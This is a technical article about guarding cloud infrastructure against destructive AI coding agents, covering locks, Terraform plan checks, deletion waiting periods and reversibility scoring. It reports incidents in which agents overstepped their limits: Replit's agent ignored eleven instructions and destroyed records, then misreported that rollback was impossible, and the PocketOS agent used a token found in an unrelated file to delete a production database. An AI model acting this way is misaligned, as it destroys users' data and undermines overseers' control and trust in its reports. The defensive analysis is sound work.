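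In AWS, a database's deletion protection flag is often only a reminder, because permission to change the database's settings usually includes permission to turn the flag off. A team that lets an agent enlarge the database has probably also let it remove the protection. An organisation-wide policy can prevent this.

Whether prevent_destroy stops an agent from deleting a resource depends on how changes reach production. An agent that edits the files and applies them itself can also remove the setting. If the agent can only propose commits, and a pipeline applies them from its own account after review, someone else has to approve the removal. Reviewers should ask why a proposed change removes that line.

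Grigorev acknowledges that someone can still remove the protections he added after the DataTalks.Club deletion, but says they add friction and prevent accidents. His agent was deleting what it took to be duplicates, and an error naming the production database would have contradicted that before anything was lost.

A reminder helps less when an agent has identified the right resource and wrongly decided to delete it. The agent may treat the error as another obstacle to finishing the task and clear the flag. A barrier works in both cases, as long as the agent can't get the other account's credentials. This condition often fails on a developer's laptop, where the agent runs with the developer's own access.

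### The Kiro case, December 2025

A 13-hour interruption at AWS shows why it matters whose permissions an agent uses. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, attributed it to Amazon's agent Kiro. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

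Amazon blames a misconfigured role, not AI, and disputes the importance of the event. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

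The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the press that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the dispute may partly be about what counts as an AWS outage.

Both accounts agree that Cost Explorer was interrupted in one region in December, that an AI tool was involved, and that the engineer had more access than intended. An AWS spokesperson also confirmed the interruption to Reuters. Amazon calls the event brief, and its published statements do not confirm the 13-hour duration or address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

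Amazon is right that the permissions made the damage possible. But its claim that any tool could have caused the same trouble assumes that an engineer with those permissions would also have deleted a live environment to make the change, which the permissions alone don't establish. The peer review that Amazon now requires is a barrier because the agent can't supply the second person's approval. A deletion flag that the engineer could clear would have been only a reminder, since Kiro reportedly had the engineer's permissions and could have cleared it too.

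### What deletion protection leaves open

Deletion protection prevents a resource from being deleted, but an agent can still ruin its contents. According to Microsoft, Azure locks apply to requests to manage a resource, not requests to use it. With a ReadOnly lock on a database server, nobody can delete the server, but an application can still delete every row in its databases.

The Replit agent's deletion was of this kind. @IT's Japanese trade-press article *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」* ("Stopped 11 times, yet the production database vanished") reports that the user told the agent eleven times not to change anything. The agent concluded that re-creating the tables was the cleanest fix and destroyed more than 1,200 records. A deletion protection flag on the database would not have applied, because an agent can re-create tables without deleting the database that holds them. Protecting rows requires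 permissions within the database and backups stored elsewhere.

Cloud storage has the same weakness. AWS blocks the deletion of a storage bucket that still contains files, which Grigorev counts as a further barrier, but this doesn't stop anyone from overwriting or deleting the files one by one. He also keeps versioned copies, so overwritten or deleted files can be recovered.

Changes to settings can do harm without deleting anything. An Azure CanNotDelete lock on a firewall still lets an authorised agent edit its rules, so the agent could open the firewall to the whole internet. A ReadOnly lock would prevent this, but it would also block every legitimate edit.

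An agent can also replace a protected resource without deleting it. If it creates a new, empty database and points the shop's application there, the old database remains intact and protected, but customers find their accounts missing. New orders accumulate in the new database, and somebody has to merge them later. Terraform could produce the same result if an engineer has told it to create replacements before destroying the originals. It would build the new database and move the application over before AWS refused to delete the old one.

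Deletion protection would have stopped one of the six changes the shop's agent made, the replacement of the load balancer. A permission policy could also have blocked the deletion of the encryption key. The new application version, the timeout, the dropped column and the firewall rule would all have gone ahead.

### The cost of locks

HashiCorp advises using prevent_destroy sparingly because it makes some configuration changes impossible to apply. Suppose the shop wants to encrypt a database that it created without encryption. AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would have to replace it, and prevent_destroy blocks the replacement. This is useful because the new database would start empty, but after copying the data across, the team still has to remove the protection and remember to put it back.

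Terraform also requires a fixed value for this setting, not one computed from other settings. A team that uses the same code for staging and production therefore can't turn the protection on for production alone, and turning it on makes staging databases harder to delete.

Azure locks can break routine operations that seem unrelated to deletion. Microsoft lists many examples:

- A ReadOnly lock on a group containing a virtual machine prevents anyone from starting or restarting the machine.
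- A CanNotDelete lock on the group that holds Azure's backups makes new backups fail, because the backup service can't clear out old restore points.
- A CanNotDelete lock on a group with a machine-learning cluster stops the cluster from removing idle machines, so the customer keeps paying for them.
- A CanNotDelete lock prevents administrators from deleting role assignments on the locked resource.

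When an agent misbehaves, an engineer who wants to withdraw its role on a locked group has to remove the lock first, which briefly exposes the group to the agent. Disabling the agent's account avoids this.

Each such interruption gives people a reason to switch the protection off, or to approve its removal without thinking. The best available figures are for approval prompts in Claude Code, not locks. According to @IT, users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it replaced one prompt during a session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 testers stopped it. That share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

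Anthropic sells the tool and the automatic check, so an independent test would help. The decline with repetition may still apply to locks. An engineer who clears the same lock every week will probably also clear it when the agent has chosen the wrong database. Locks therefore work best on a few resources that the team almost never needs to delete.

### Checks that read a Terraform plan

In the HashiCorp forum thread, apparentlymart left each team to write its own program for judging whether a Terraform plan is safe. A basic one can be short. The pipeline converts the saved plan to JSON, in which each resource has a list of planned actions. A deletion appears as "delete", and a replacement as "delete" and "create" together. The program then stops the pipeline if it finds a deletion that matters:

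```python
import json, sys

HOLDS_DATA = {"aws_db_instance", "aws_s3_bucket", "aws_ebs_volume"}

with open("plan.json") as f:
    plan = json.load(f)

for r in plan.get("resource_changes", []):
    if r["type"] in HOLDS_DATA and "delete" in r["change"]["actions"]:
        sys.exit("A person must approve: " + r["address"])
```

The program checks only databases, storage buckets and disks. A check that stopped every deletion would also stop the routine replacement of machines and firewall rules, and engineers would soon start approving deletions without reviewing them. A team might also limit the total number of deletions, so that a person reviews a plan to remove forty harmless resources. After the check passes, the pipeline has to apply the same saved plan, because a new one could contain different actions.

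A check that searches a Terraform plan for "delete" misses changes that prepare for a deletion. Turning off a database's deletion protection appears in the plan as an ordinary update, and the summary shows nothing to destroy. The check should therefore also stop any plan that weakens a resource's protection or removes a protected resource from Terraform's management. It still can't detect whether an update will damage the data in a database, because the plan lists only settings.

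HCP Terraform can run such checks as policies with different enforcement levels. In Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, a failed "advisory" policy only produces a warning. People with the right permission can override a "soft mandatory" policy, and nobody can override a "hard mandatory" one during a run. A team that lets agents start runs should give the override permission only to people.

A plan check is only a reminder if the agent can edit the check or the pipeline that runs it. It also doesn't cover changes the agent makes with its own cloud credentials, because a direct request to the provider produces no Terraform plan. The pipeline should therefore hold the only credentials that can change production, and its code should be in a repository where the agent can't approve changes.

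One person with one platform can read every plan by hand, as Grigorev does. In a company that applies dozens of plans a day, people are more likely to read the dangerous ones if a check sends them only those.

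## Deleted keys, addresses and names: waiting periods and permanent loss

When a deletion gets past the locks and plan checks, creating the resource again under the same name may not undo it. A recreated load balancer works, though it has a new address. A new encryption key called `shop-archive` can't read anything the old `shop-archive` encrypted, because it contains different random bytes. People choose names and can reuse them, but an object's identity depends on things like its secret contents or an internal number from the provider. An agent that checks its repair by looking for the name will find it and may wrongly report that it has undone the deletion.

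### Encryption keys

Cloud providers keep encryption keys in a key management service, which encrypts and decrypts on request and normally never releases the keys. For large files, the service issues a separate data key. The application encrypts the file with the data key and stores an encrypted copy of the data key beside the file. To read the file later, the application has the service decrypt that copy. Once the service has destroyed its own key, nobody can decrypt the data key, and every copy of the file, including backups, is unreadable.

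Rotating, disabling and deleting a key have very different effects on data that already exists:

| Operation | Existing data | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rotation | Readable, because the service keeps the old key material | None needed |
| Manual rotation, which creates a second key | Readable only while the first key still works | Point the application at the first key again |
| Disabling | Unreadable until somebody enables the key | Enable it |
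| Requesting deletion | Unreadable during the waiting period | Cancel before the deadline, then enable the key |
| Completed deletion | Permanently unreadable | None |

In AWS, automatic rotation replaces an encryption key's material once a year by default and leaves the key's identifier unchanged. In manual rotation, an engineer creates a new key and moves the alias, the name that applications use, from the old key to the new one. Neither method re-encrypts existing files. After a manual rotation, the old key looks unused because no alias or code refers to it, but files encrypted with it still can't be decrypted without it.

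An agent can easily get this wrong because "rotation" is also the word for replacing passwords. Rotating a password properly ends with revoking the old one, but an agent that finishes rotating an encryption key by deleting the old key destroys the data that key was protecting.

### The shop's deleted key, day by day

Suppose the shop rotated its archive key by hand last June, and only the old key can decrypt invoices from before then. On 3 March at 14:18 the agent finds that the old key has no alias and asks AWS to delete it. AWS first imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. The key stops working immediately, so anything that still needs it should fail while someone can still cancel the deletion.

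| Time | If the agent chose 7 days | If it accepted 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:18 | The key stops working | The key stops working |
| 3 March, 16:00 | The engineer asks for a rollback and can still cancel | The same |
| 10 March, 14:18 | Last chance to cancel | The key is still recoverable |
| 1 April, 02:00 | The monthly accounts job can't read the old invoices, 22 days too late | The same job fails, with about 36 hours left to cancel |
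| 2 April, 14:18 | | Last chance to cancel |

At 16:00 on 3 March the repair takes two commands, one to cancel the key's deletion and one to re-enable the key, because AWS leaves a key disabled after somebody cancels its deletion. An agent that runs only the first command will see a successful result, but the invoices will remain unreadable.

The failure could also come sooner. The engineer planned to restore the dropped delivery notes from a backup. If the old key had also encrypted the backups, that restore would fail the same afternoon, which would be lucky because it would expose the deletion early. But a program that holds a decrypted data key in memory may keep working until somebody restarts it.

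A waiting period protects only data that a person or program tries to read before the period ends. A yearly tax job could fail to run even within the 30-day period. Disabling the key would have revealed the same dependencies with no deadline, and keeping a key in AWS costs about a dollar a month. A company can also write an AWS policy that denies deletion requests with a waiting period below a set minimum, so that an agent can't choose seven days.

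### Credentials

A revoked credential, such as a password or an API token, stays revoked. Its replacement has a different value, and every program using the old value fails until somebody gives it the new one. If the agent revokes the token that the shop's warehouse software uses, it can issue another in seconds, but the software can't fetch orders until warehouse staff install the new token.

The safe order is to create the replacement first, move every client to it, deactivate the old credential, and delete it only after a quiet period. AWS supports this by allowing each user two access keys at a time and letting an engineer deactivate one without deleting it. Deletion has no waiting period, which is right for a stolen key because it has to stop working at once.

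Services that store secrets offer waiting periods, but these protect only the stored copy. As with a Kubernetes Secret, restoring an old password is useless once the database has a new one.

### Addresses

When a customer releases a public IP address, the provider returns it to a shared pool and may give it to another customer. If a shop releases its address but its domain name still points there, the shop's visitors reach whoever holds the address now. If the shop's payment company accepts connections only from the old address, it now accepts them from the new holder, who would usually still need a password.

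AWS lets a customer ask for a released address back, but this works only if no other account has received it. Otherwise the shop has to correct every record of the old address, as it did after the load balancer's replacement. The load balancer's generated network name is less likely to be taken over, because a stranger can't simply request it.

### Names

Storage bucket names in AWS have traditionally been unique across all customers, so deleting a bucket frees its name for anyone to use. Someone else can then create a bucket with that name, receive files that old programs still upload, and serve altered files to programs that still download from it. AWS therefore advises customers who want to keep a name to empty the bucket rather than delete it.

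Domain names pose the same risk on a larger scale. Anyone who registers a lapsed domain can receive its email, including password resets for accounts that the previous owner opened with an address at that domain.

AWS permissions, by contrast, follow a role's identity rather than its name. Suppose a partner company's account trusts the shop's role `order-export`, a set of permissions that a program can take on. When the partner saves that rule, AWS converts the role's name into an internal identifier. If the agent deletes the role and creates another called `order-export`, the partner's rule still refers to the old identifier, so AWS refuses the new role until the partner saves the rule again. AWS does this deliberately, because otherwise anyone able to recreate a deleted role could inherit the trust others had placed in it.

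### Waiting periods at the main providers

The table gives the periods that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and ICANN (the body that coordinates internet domain names) had published by 2025. Providers revise these figures (Google Cloud's default for keys used to be 24 hours), so a team should check the current documentation before relying on them.

| What somebody deletes | Minimum | Default | Who can cancel |
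|---|---|---|---|
| AWS encryption key | 7 days | 30 days | An account with permission to cancel key deletion |
| Google Cloud encryption key version | 24 hours for most keys | 30 days | An account with permission to restore key versions |
| Azure key or secret | 7 days | 90 days | An account with permission to recover it |
| AWS stored secret | 7 days, or none if the request forces deletion | 30 days | An account with permission to restore secrets |
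| Google Cloud stored secret | None | None | Nobody, though a team can turn on a delay for destroying individual versions |
| AWS storage bucket | None | None | Nobody |
| Google Cloud storage bucket | 7 days, or none if the team turns retention off | 7 days | An account with permission to restore buckets |
| Azure storage container | 1 day, if the team turns retention on | 7 days for storage accounts created in the web portal | An account with permission to restore containers |
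| Public IP address at all three | None | None | Nobody, apart from AWS's possible return of an unclaimed address |
| Generic domain such as a .com | 30 days | 30 days | The former holder, through the registrar and usually for a fee |

The 30-day period for restoring a deleted domain begins when the registrar deletes the name, which for an expired domain can be weeks after the expiry date. Once it ends, nobody can restore the domain, and five days later anyone can register it. Country-code registries, such as the one for .uk, set their own rules. AWS roles and access keys have no waiting period, but Google Cloud can often restore a deleted service account (an identity for programs, similar to an AWS role) within 30 days.

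Some of these waiting periods can be cut short. In Azure, an account with the "purge" permission can destroy a deleted key before its period ends, unless the team has turned on purge protection. If an ordinary deletion seems to have failed and an agent forces it, the same command can skip the waiting period.

### The PocketOS deletion, 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion. According to Crane, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment on a Friday afternoon when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk storage attached to a service, at the company's hosting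 provider, Railway.

The agent didn't have permission to do this, so it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know that it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, which deleted the production database and its volume-level backups within nine seconds.

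When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such statements from patterns in text, so the agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The mistake it describes is still plausible, because the request contained only an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, which doesn't indicate that the volume holds production data.

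Crane says he publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and another employee within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, he still had no answer on whether Railway could recover the data. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company kept billing newer customers, although they had no account in the restored database.

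### The delay that the API lacked

Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, confirmed after the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that `volumeDelete` took effect immediately when the agent used the API, while the same deletion in Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

Railway knew of the difference beforehand. On 13 April, another customer reported in *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same API request. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately." Railway's API guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, also warned that the request deletes a volume permanently. But Railway had been advertising a 48-hour grace period in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*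 (Abdelwahab), and a customer who read only that post could reasonably have expected every deletion to be covered.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens limited to one project or one environment, and says that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Both are partly right. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab describes none limited to one kind of operation, so Crane couldn't have made one that only managed domains. Crane later accepted some blame, telling critics that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer," PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports.

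### How much data came back

Reports of the loss conflict mainly because they describe different days. Crane wrote his post on Saturday, when the best backup he had was three months old. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss" in a summary labelled as AI-generated, which matches what was known that Saturday. Railway then recovered a more recent backup, and Crane announced that the data was back.

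Reports also differ on the date of that announcement. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, gives Sunday, and Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) gives Monday. A post made late on Sunday in the United States would be dated Monday in Europe, which would explain the difference. Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, so most of the delay was spent reaching somebody who could do it.

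The copy came from what Abdelwahab calls disaster backups, which Railway keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He says the API request had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that the customer now has "all their data" back. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration only as "apparently in full".

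PocketOS appears to have recovered the missing three months of data. Neither company has published the time of the recovered backup or a count of records, so some data from the final hours may have been lost. Any bookings that rental companies entered in the older copy over the weekend would also have had to be merged with the recovered data.

Other customers can't count on the same recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, the Railway employee who replied to antjanlaban called that user's deletion permanent and didn't mention disaster backups.

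### What a 48-hour delay changes

Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour waiting period and now delays deleting the backups too. With this delay, PocketOS would probably still have had an outage on Friday, but Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself. The deadline for cancelling would have been Sunday afternoon, so a company that noticed on Monday morning would have missed it.

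According to a reply in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, Railway emails the account holder a restoration link when somebody deletes a volume. This is useful when an agent deletes the volume, because the email warns a person regardless of what the agent reports, but it is less useful if the agent also manages that inbox.

Crane asked for a different safeguard, a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message or typing the volume's name. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that an agent trying to delete something would answer "yes" or make the second API call. They are right about typing a name, which an agent can do as easily as a person, but a text message to a person's phone is much harder for it to answer. Several commenters preferred narrower permissions or a delay. The two work well together, since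 permissions prevent the deletions a team can foresee and a delay gives the team time to undo others.

The delay has caused new problems. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user named meirelon found that Railway reported success but still listed the volume. Meirelon assumed the deletion had failed and ran it five times before learning that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command. A message such as "queued for deletion, kept for 48 hours", which meirelon suggested, would solve this. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another user reports that a volume waiting for deletion still counted against the account's storage limit, and asks how to delete it at once. A clearer message would not solve that problem, which comes from keeping the data.

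The delay also doesn't cover data destroyed inside a volume. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) describes accidentally replacing a database volume in May 2026. According to the reply, the 48-hour period applies if the old volume was deleted, but not if it was wiped. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing bookings and financial records to a database command that drops a whole group of tables, and asks for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that Railway keeps snapshots of deleted volumes, but this volume was intact and a valid command had removed the data, so without the customer's own backups there was nothing to restore.

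## Judging before a change whether it can be undone

The PocketOS agent's deletion would have been reversible for 48 hours if it had gone through Railway's dashboard instead of the API. To judge beforehand whether it can undo a change, an agent therefore has to consider the circumstances as well as the command.

### One command in four settings

Suppose the shop's agent uploads a new price list to cloud storage, over the old one:

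```
aws s3 cp prices.csv s3://shop-data/prices.csv
```

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

| Circumstances | Can the agent undo the upload? |
|---|---|
| The bucket keeps no old versions | No, because the upload destroyed the only copy |
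| The bucket keeps old versions, the agent may read them, and nobody has used the new list | Yes, exactly |
| The bucket keeps old versions, but only an administrator may read them | Not without the administrator |
| The bucket keeps old versions, but customers have already ordered at the new prices | It can restore the file but not the orders |

Later work by other people is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. Waghmare and Sufi tested it on small databases and files. In one test, an agent's tool created a table, and dropping the table returned the database to its starting state. In another, somebody added a row to the table before it was dropped. Dropping the table deleted that row too, but the database again matched its starting state, so a check that compared only the states before the change and after the rollback would have approved it.

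Restoring the saved copy of a text file likewise erased a person's work in all eight cases where they had edited the file after the agent. A merge that removed only the agent's edit worked in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, both edits changed the same line, and the merge stopped without changing the file. With Git, the usual command for undoing the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

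These tests are few, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to probe particular claims, so they don't show how often such losses happen.

### Reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes for the calls an agent makes to its tools. The examples from the shop are additions.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act freely | Reading the order logs |
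| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify | Overwriting the price list when a version is saved and nobody has used the new one |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an agreed budget | Charging a card that the shop can refund |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Revoking the warehouse's token |
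| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Emailing customer records to the wrong company |

A class describes what happens if the call succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover a faulty tool. It also doesn't measure severity, since a compensable action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. The software that assigns the classes gives R4 to any call it doesn't recognise.

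The same tool can belong to different classes depending on its arguments. A team can lower a call's class by saving the earlier state first, but the software applies the original class unless it gets confirmation that the copy exists before the call runs. The software doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

### How far to trust the labels

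Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 333 tools R0 and 115 R4, and the other 88 fell in between.

MCP also lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with their own labels for 481 tools, and they differed for 118, about a quarter. Some of the mismatches come from the method of comparison. For example, the hints have no equivalent of R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools counted as mismatches.

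Twenty of the disagreements matter more because the hints would let an agent act without approval where the registry requires it. Ten of those tools had a read-only hint from their makers but an R4 label in the registry. For another 41 tools, the hints were stricter than the registry, so following them would produce more approval prompts.

The comparison can't show which side is right, because the registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI help. Only Sufi reviewed any of them, rating a sample of 148 tools, 139 of them by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. For one browser tool, the AI missed an option that writes a file and proposed rating the tool as harmless.

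The draft R1 labels were the least reliable. The sample included all 31 tools with that label, and Sufi's review left one at R1 and raised the other 30. Under R1, an agent may change something and only report it afterwards, so a team that relied on the draft labels would be least protected where it had given the agent the most freedom.

Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that the classes reduce harm. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one early-2025 model and counted the points where their software would have paused for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack, in which planted text misled the agent, to a particular action. The software would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simple rule that asks before every write would have paused before 18. The software would have paused before the other 11 because it treats web pages as a possible route for leaking data, which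 has little to do with undoing changes. In ordinary runs, the software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. Nobody answered these prompts, so the replay can't show what a refusal would have prevented.

### Terraform tools

The registry includes seven Terraform tools, but Waghmare and Sufi left them out of the comparison because they couldn't verify the tools' hints in the sources they used. They don't give a class for any of the seven, and their totals show only that none is labeled R3.

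Giving each Terraform tool a fixed reversibility class would be of limited use. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference* lists about 60 tools, including `action_run`, which can apply, discard or cancel a run. Applying a run might add a label to a machine or destroy a database. Rules that check the tool's arguments could separate "apply" from "discard", but the request presumably identifies only the run, not the resources in its plan.

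HashiCorp's own protection is a single switch, which is off by default. An operator who turns it on so that an agent can discard old plans also lets the agent apply plans, delete teams, and start automatically approved runs that destroy infrastructure, as far as the agent's token allows. The labels are also inconsistent, since HashiCorp describes creating a workspace as "a destructive operation" but the tool that does this doesn't need the switch.

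For Terraform, a program should classify the plan instead of the tool. The same server can return the plan in machine-readable form, and the program could give the run the highest class of any change in the plan. Adding a label would be R1, and destroying a database would be R4 unless the program had confirmed that a separate snapshot exists. This fits the proposal by Qiu and colleagues to work out a rollback before each update.

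### GuardedAct's rollback confidence

GuardedAct scores each proposed action with a number instead of assigning it a class. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, designed it for repairing applications that consist of many small services. A language model reads a diagnosis and proposes repairs from a list of five types: restarting a service, draining it (moving work away from it), shifting traffic, limiting the rate of requests, and rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct tries each proposal on a simplified copy of the system that replays the last five minutes of measurements. It then calculates how far the damage would spread, which Cai and colleagues call the blast radius:

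blast radius = sum over nearby services of (traffic weight × share of simulated time in trouble)

The traffic weight runs from 0 to 1. A service is in trouble when its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The second formula combines the blast radius with a reversibility score, *r*:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the proposals) × (1 − *r*)

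Cai and colleagues set *r* from 30 recovery records that they labelled by hand, an average of six per action type. Configuration rollback scores 0.90, rate limiting 0.45, traffic shifting 0.30, draining 0.20 and restarting 0.10. GuardedAct carries out an action if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

They injected five kinds of fault into a test application, a social network running in 30 Pods, and repeated each 100 times.

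| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Model limited to the five actions | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Attempted rollbacks that worked | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Average time to recover | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

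GuardedAct did best on every measure of safety, though one rollback in ten still failed. Its simulation added only about eight seconds. But more than half of the reduction in damage, 11.4 of 20.4 percentage points, came from limiting the model to five actions, which any team can do without a score. The simulation and the threshold accounted for the rest, and a person had to review about one action in three. Cai and colleagues don't explain how these reviews fit into an average recovery time of about a minute.

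Two of the other results are hard to reconcile. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3 raised the recovery rate to 94%, but removing the threshold cut recovery by 14 to 20 points. At 0.3, GuardedAct sent only 5% of actions to a person, so those few actions would have to account for the whole drop.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's checkout is failing and the model proposes three repairs. In the simulation, restarting checkout puts the storefront (traffic weight 0.9) in trouble for 12 of 60 seconds and the email service (weight 0.2) for 6 of 60. Multiplying each service's weight by its fraction of time in trouble and adding the results gives a blast radius of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.20. These numbers are invented, as are the blast radii of the other two repairs.

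| Proposal | *r* | Blast radius | Rollback confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the configuration | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98 | Carry out |
| Restart checkout | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 | Carry out |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 − 1 × 0.7 = 0.30 | Ask a person |

If the model had not proposed shifting traffic, the restart would have had the largest blast radius on the list. Its confidence would then fall to 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, and GuardedAct would send the decision to a person, even though the restart would affect the shop in the same way. A model can therefore accidentally get a risky action approved by listing a worse one beside it. Dividing each blast radius by a fixed limit, such as the largest the team will tolerate, would fix this.

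### One score for two questions

Combining blast radius and reversibility in one number lets a small blast radius make up for a missing undo. With the 0.6 threshold, an action that nobody could reverse (*r* = 0) passes whenever its blast radius is at most 40% of the largest. This is sensible for a short restart, which can't be undone but doesn't need to be if the service returns after a few seconds. None of GuardedAct's five actions is meant to delete stored data, so Cai and colleagues could reasonably accept this.

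The trade would fail if somebody added deletions to the list. When the shop's agent deleted its old encryption key, nothing needed the key for weeks. A one-minute simulation would find no service affected, so the blast radius would be zero and the rollback confidence 1, whatever the value of *r*.

A change's reversibility can also offset its reach. Rollback confidence can't fall below *r*, so a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90 and passes, even if it affects every service. But a rollback isn't always safe. Knight Capital's attempted rollback spread its fault from one server to eight, and the Kubernetes undo in the shop stalled on a changed timeout.

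Two separate tests would avoid both errors. The first would check the three requirements for restoration, and a change that failed any of them would go to a person unless an acceptable compensation existed. The second would limit how many customers the change could affect before somebody noticed a fault. Operators would lose the convenience of a single threshold, and harmless restarts would need an exemption. The research system STRATUS applies the first test strictly by barring its agents from actions that have no undo.

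Both tests depend on good information. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes a complete map of which services depend on each other, and that GuardedAct may repair the wrong service if the diagnosis is mistaken.

### The Replit agent's word

Asking the agent whether it can undo a change takes less work. The best-known test of such an answer is the Replit incident of July 2025, although the user asked after the deletion.

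The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post, in which he wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then tried the rollback: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

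Other accounts describe the recovery differently. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", and a 2026 article in The Stack mentions both developers restoring old backups by hand and Lemkin rolling back within a couple of hours. Lemkin's own post is the most direct source, and "manually" may only mean that he started the rollback himself.

The correct answer was in Replit's quick-start documentation, which, as quoted by The Stack, states that a rollback returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses "any database changes". The same passage says the rollback affects the development environment, so a careful reader might have doubted that it covered live data. At the time, however, an agent working in development could reach the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterwards that the company was automatically separating development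 from production and improving its rollback systems.

The agent made a plausible claim about a feature it hadn't tried, but it need not have been lying. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

Before a change, an agent that wrongly judges it reversible can cause a permanent loss, while one that wrongly judges it irreversible only makes an unnecessary approval request. After a change, wrongly telling a user that it can't be undone can also do harm. The user may start entering data again, and a later rollback would discard the new entries.

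One case can't show how often agents misjudge whether a change can be undone, but it does show that an agent's answer shouldn't decide whether the change goes ahead. A team can require facts that a program can check: the identifier of the saved copy, when the system made it, the command that restores it, and the account allowed to run that command. The program should open the copy as well as find it in a list, because a console can show a backup event when no snapshot exists, as AWS's did after the DataTalks.Club deletion.

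### Counts of agents' deletions

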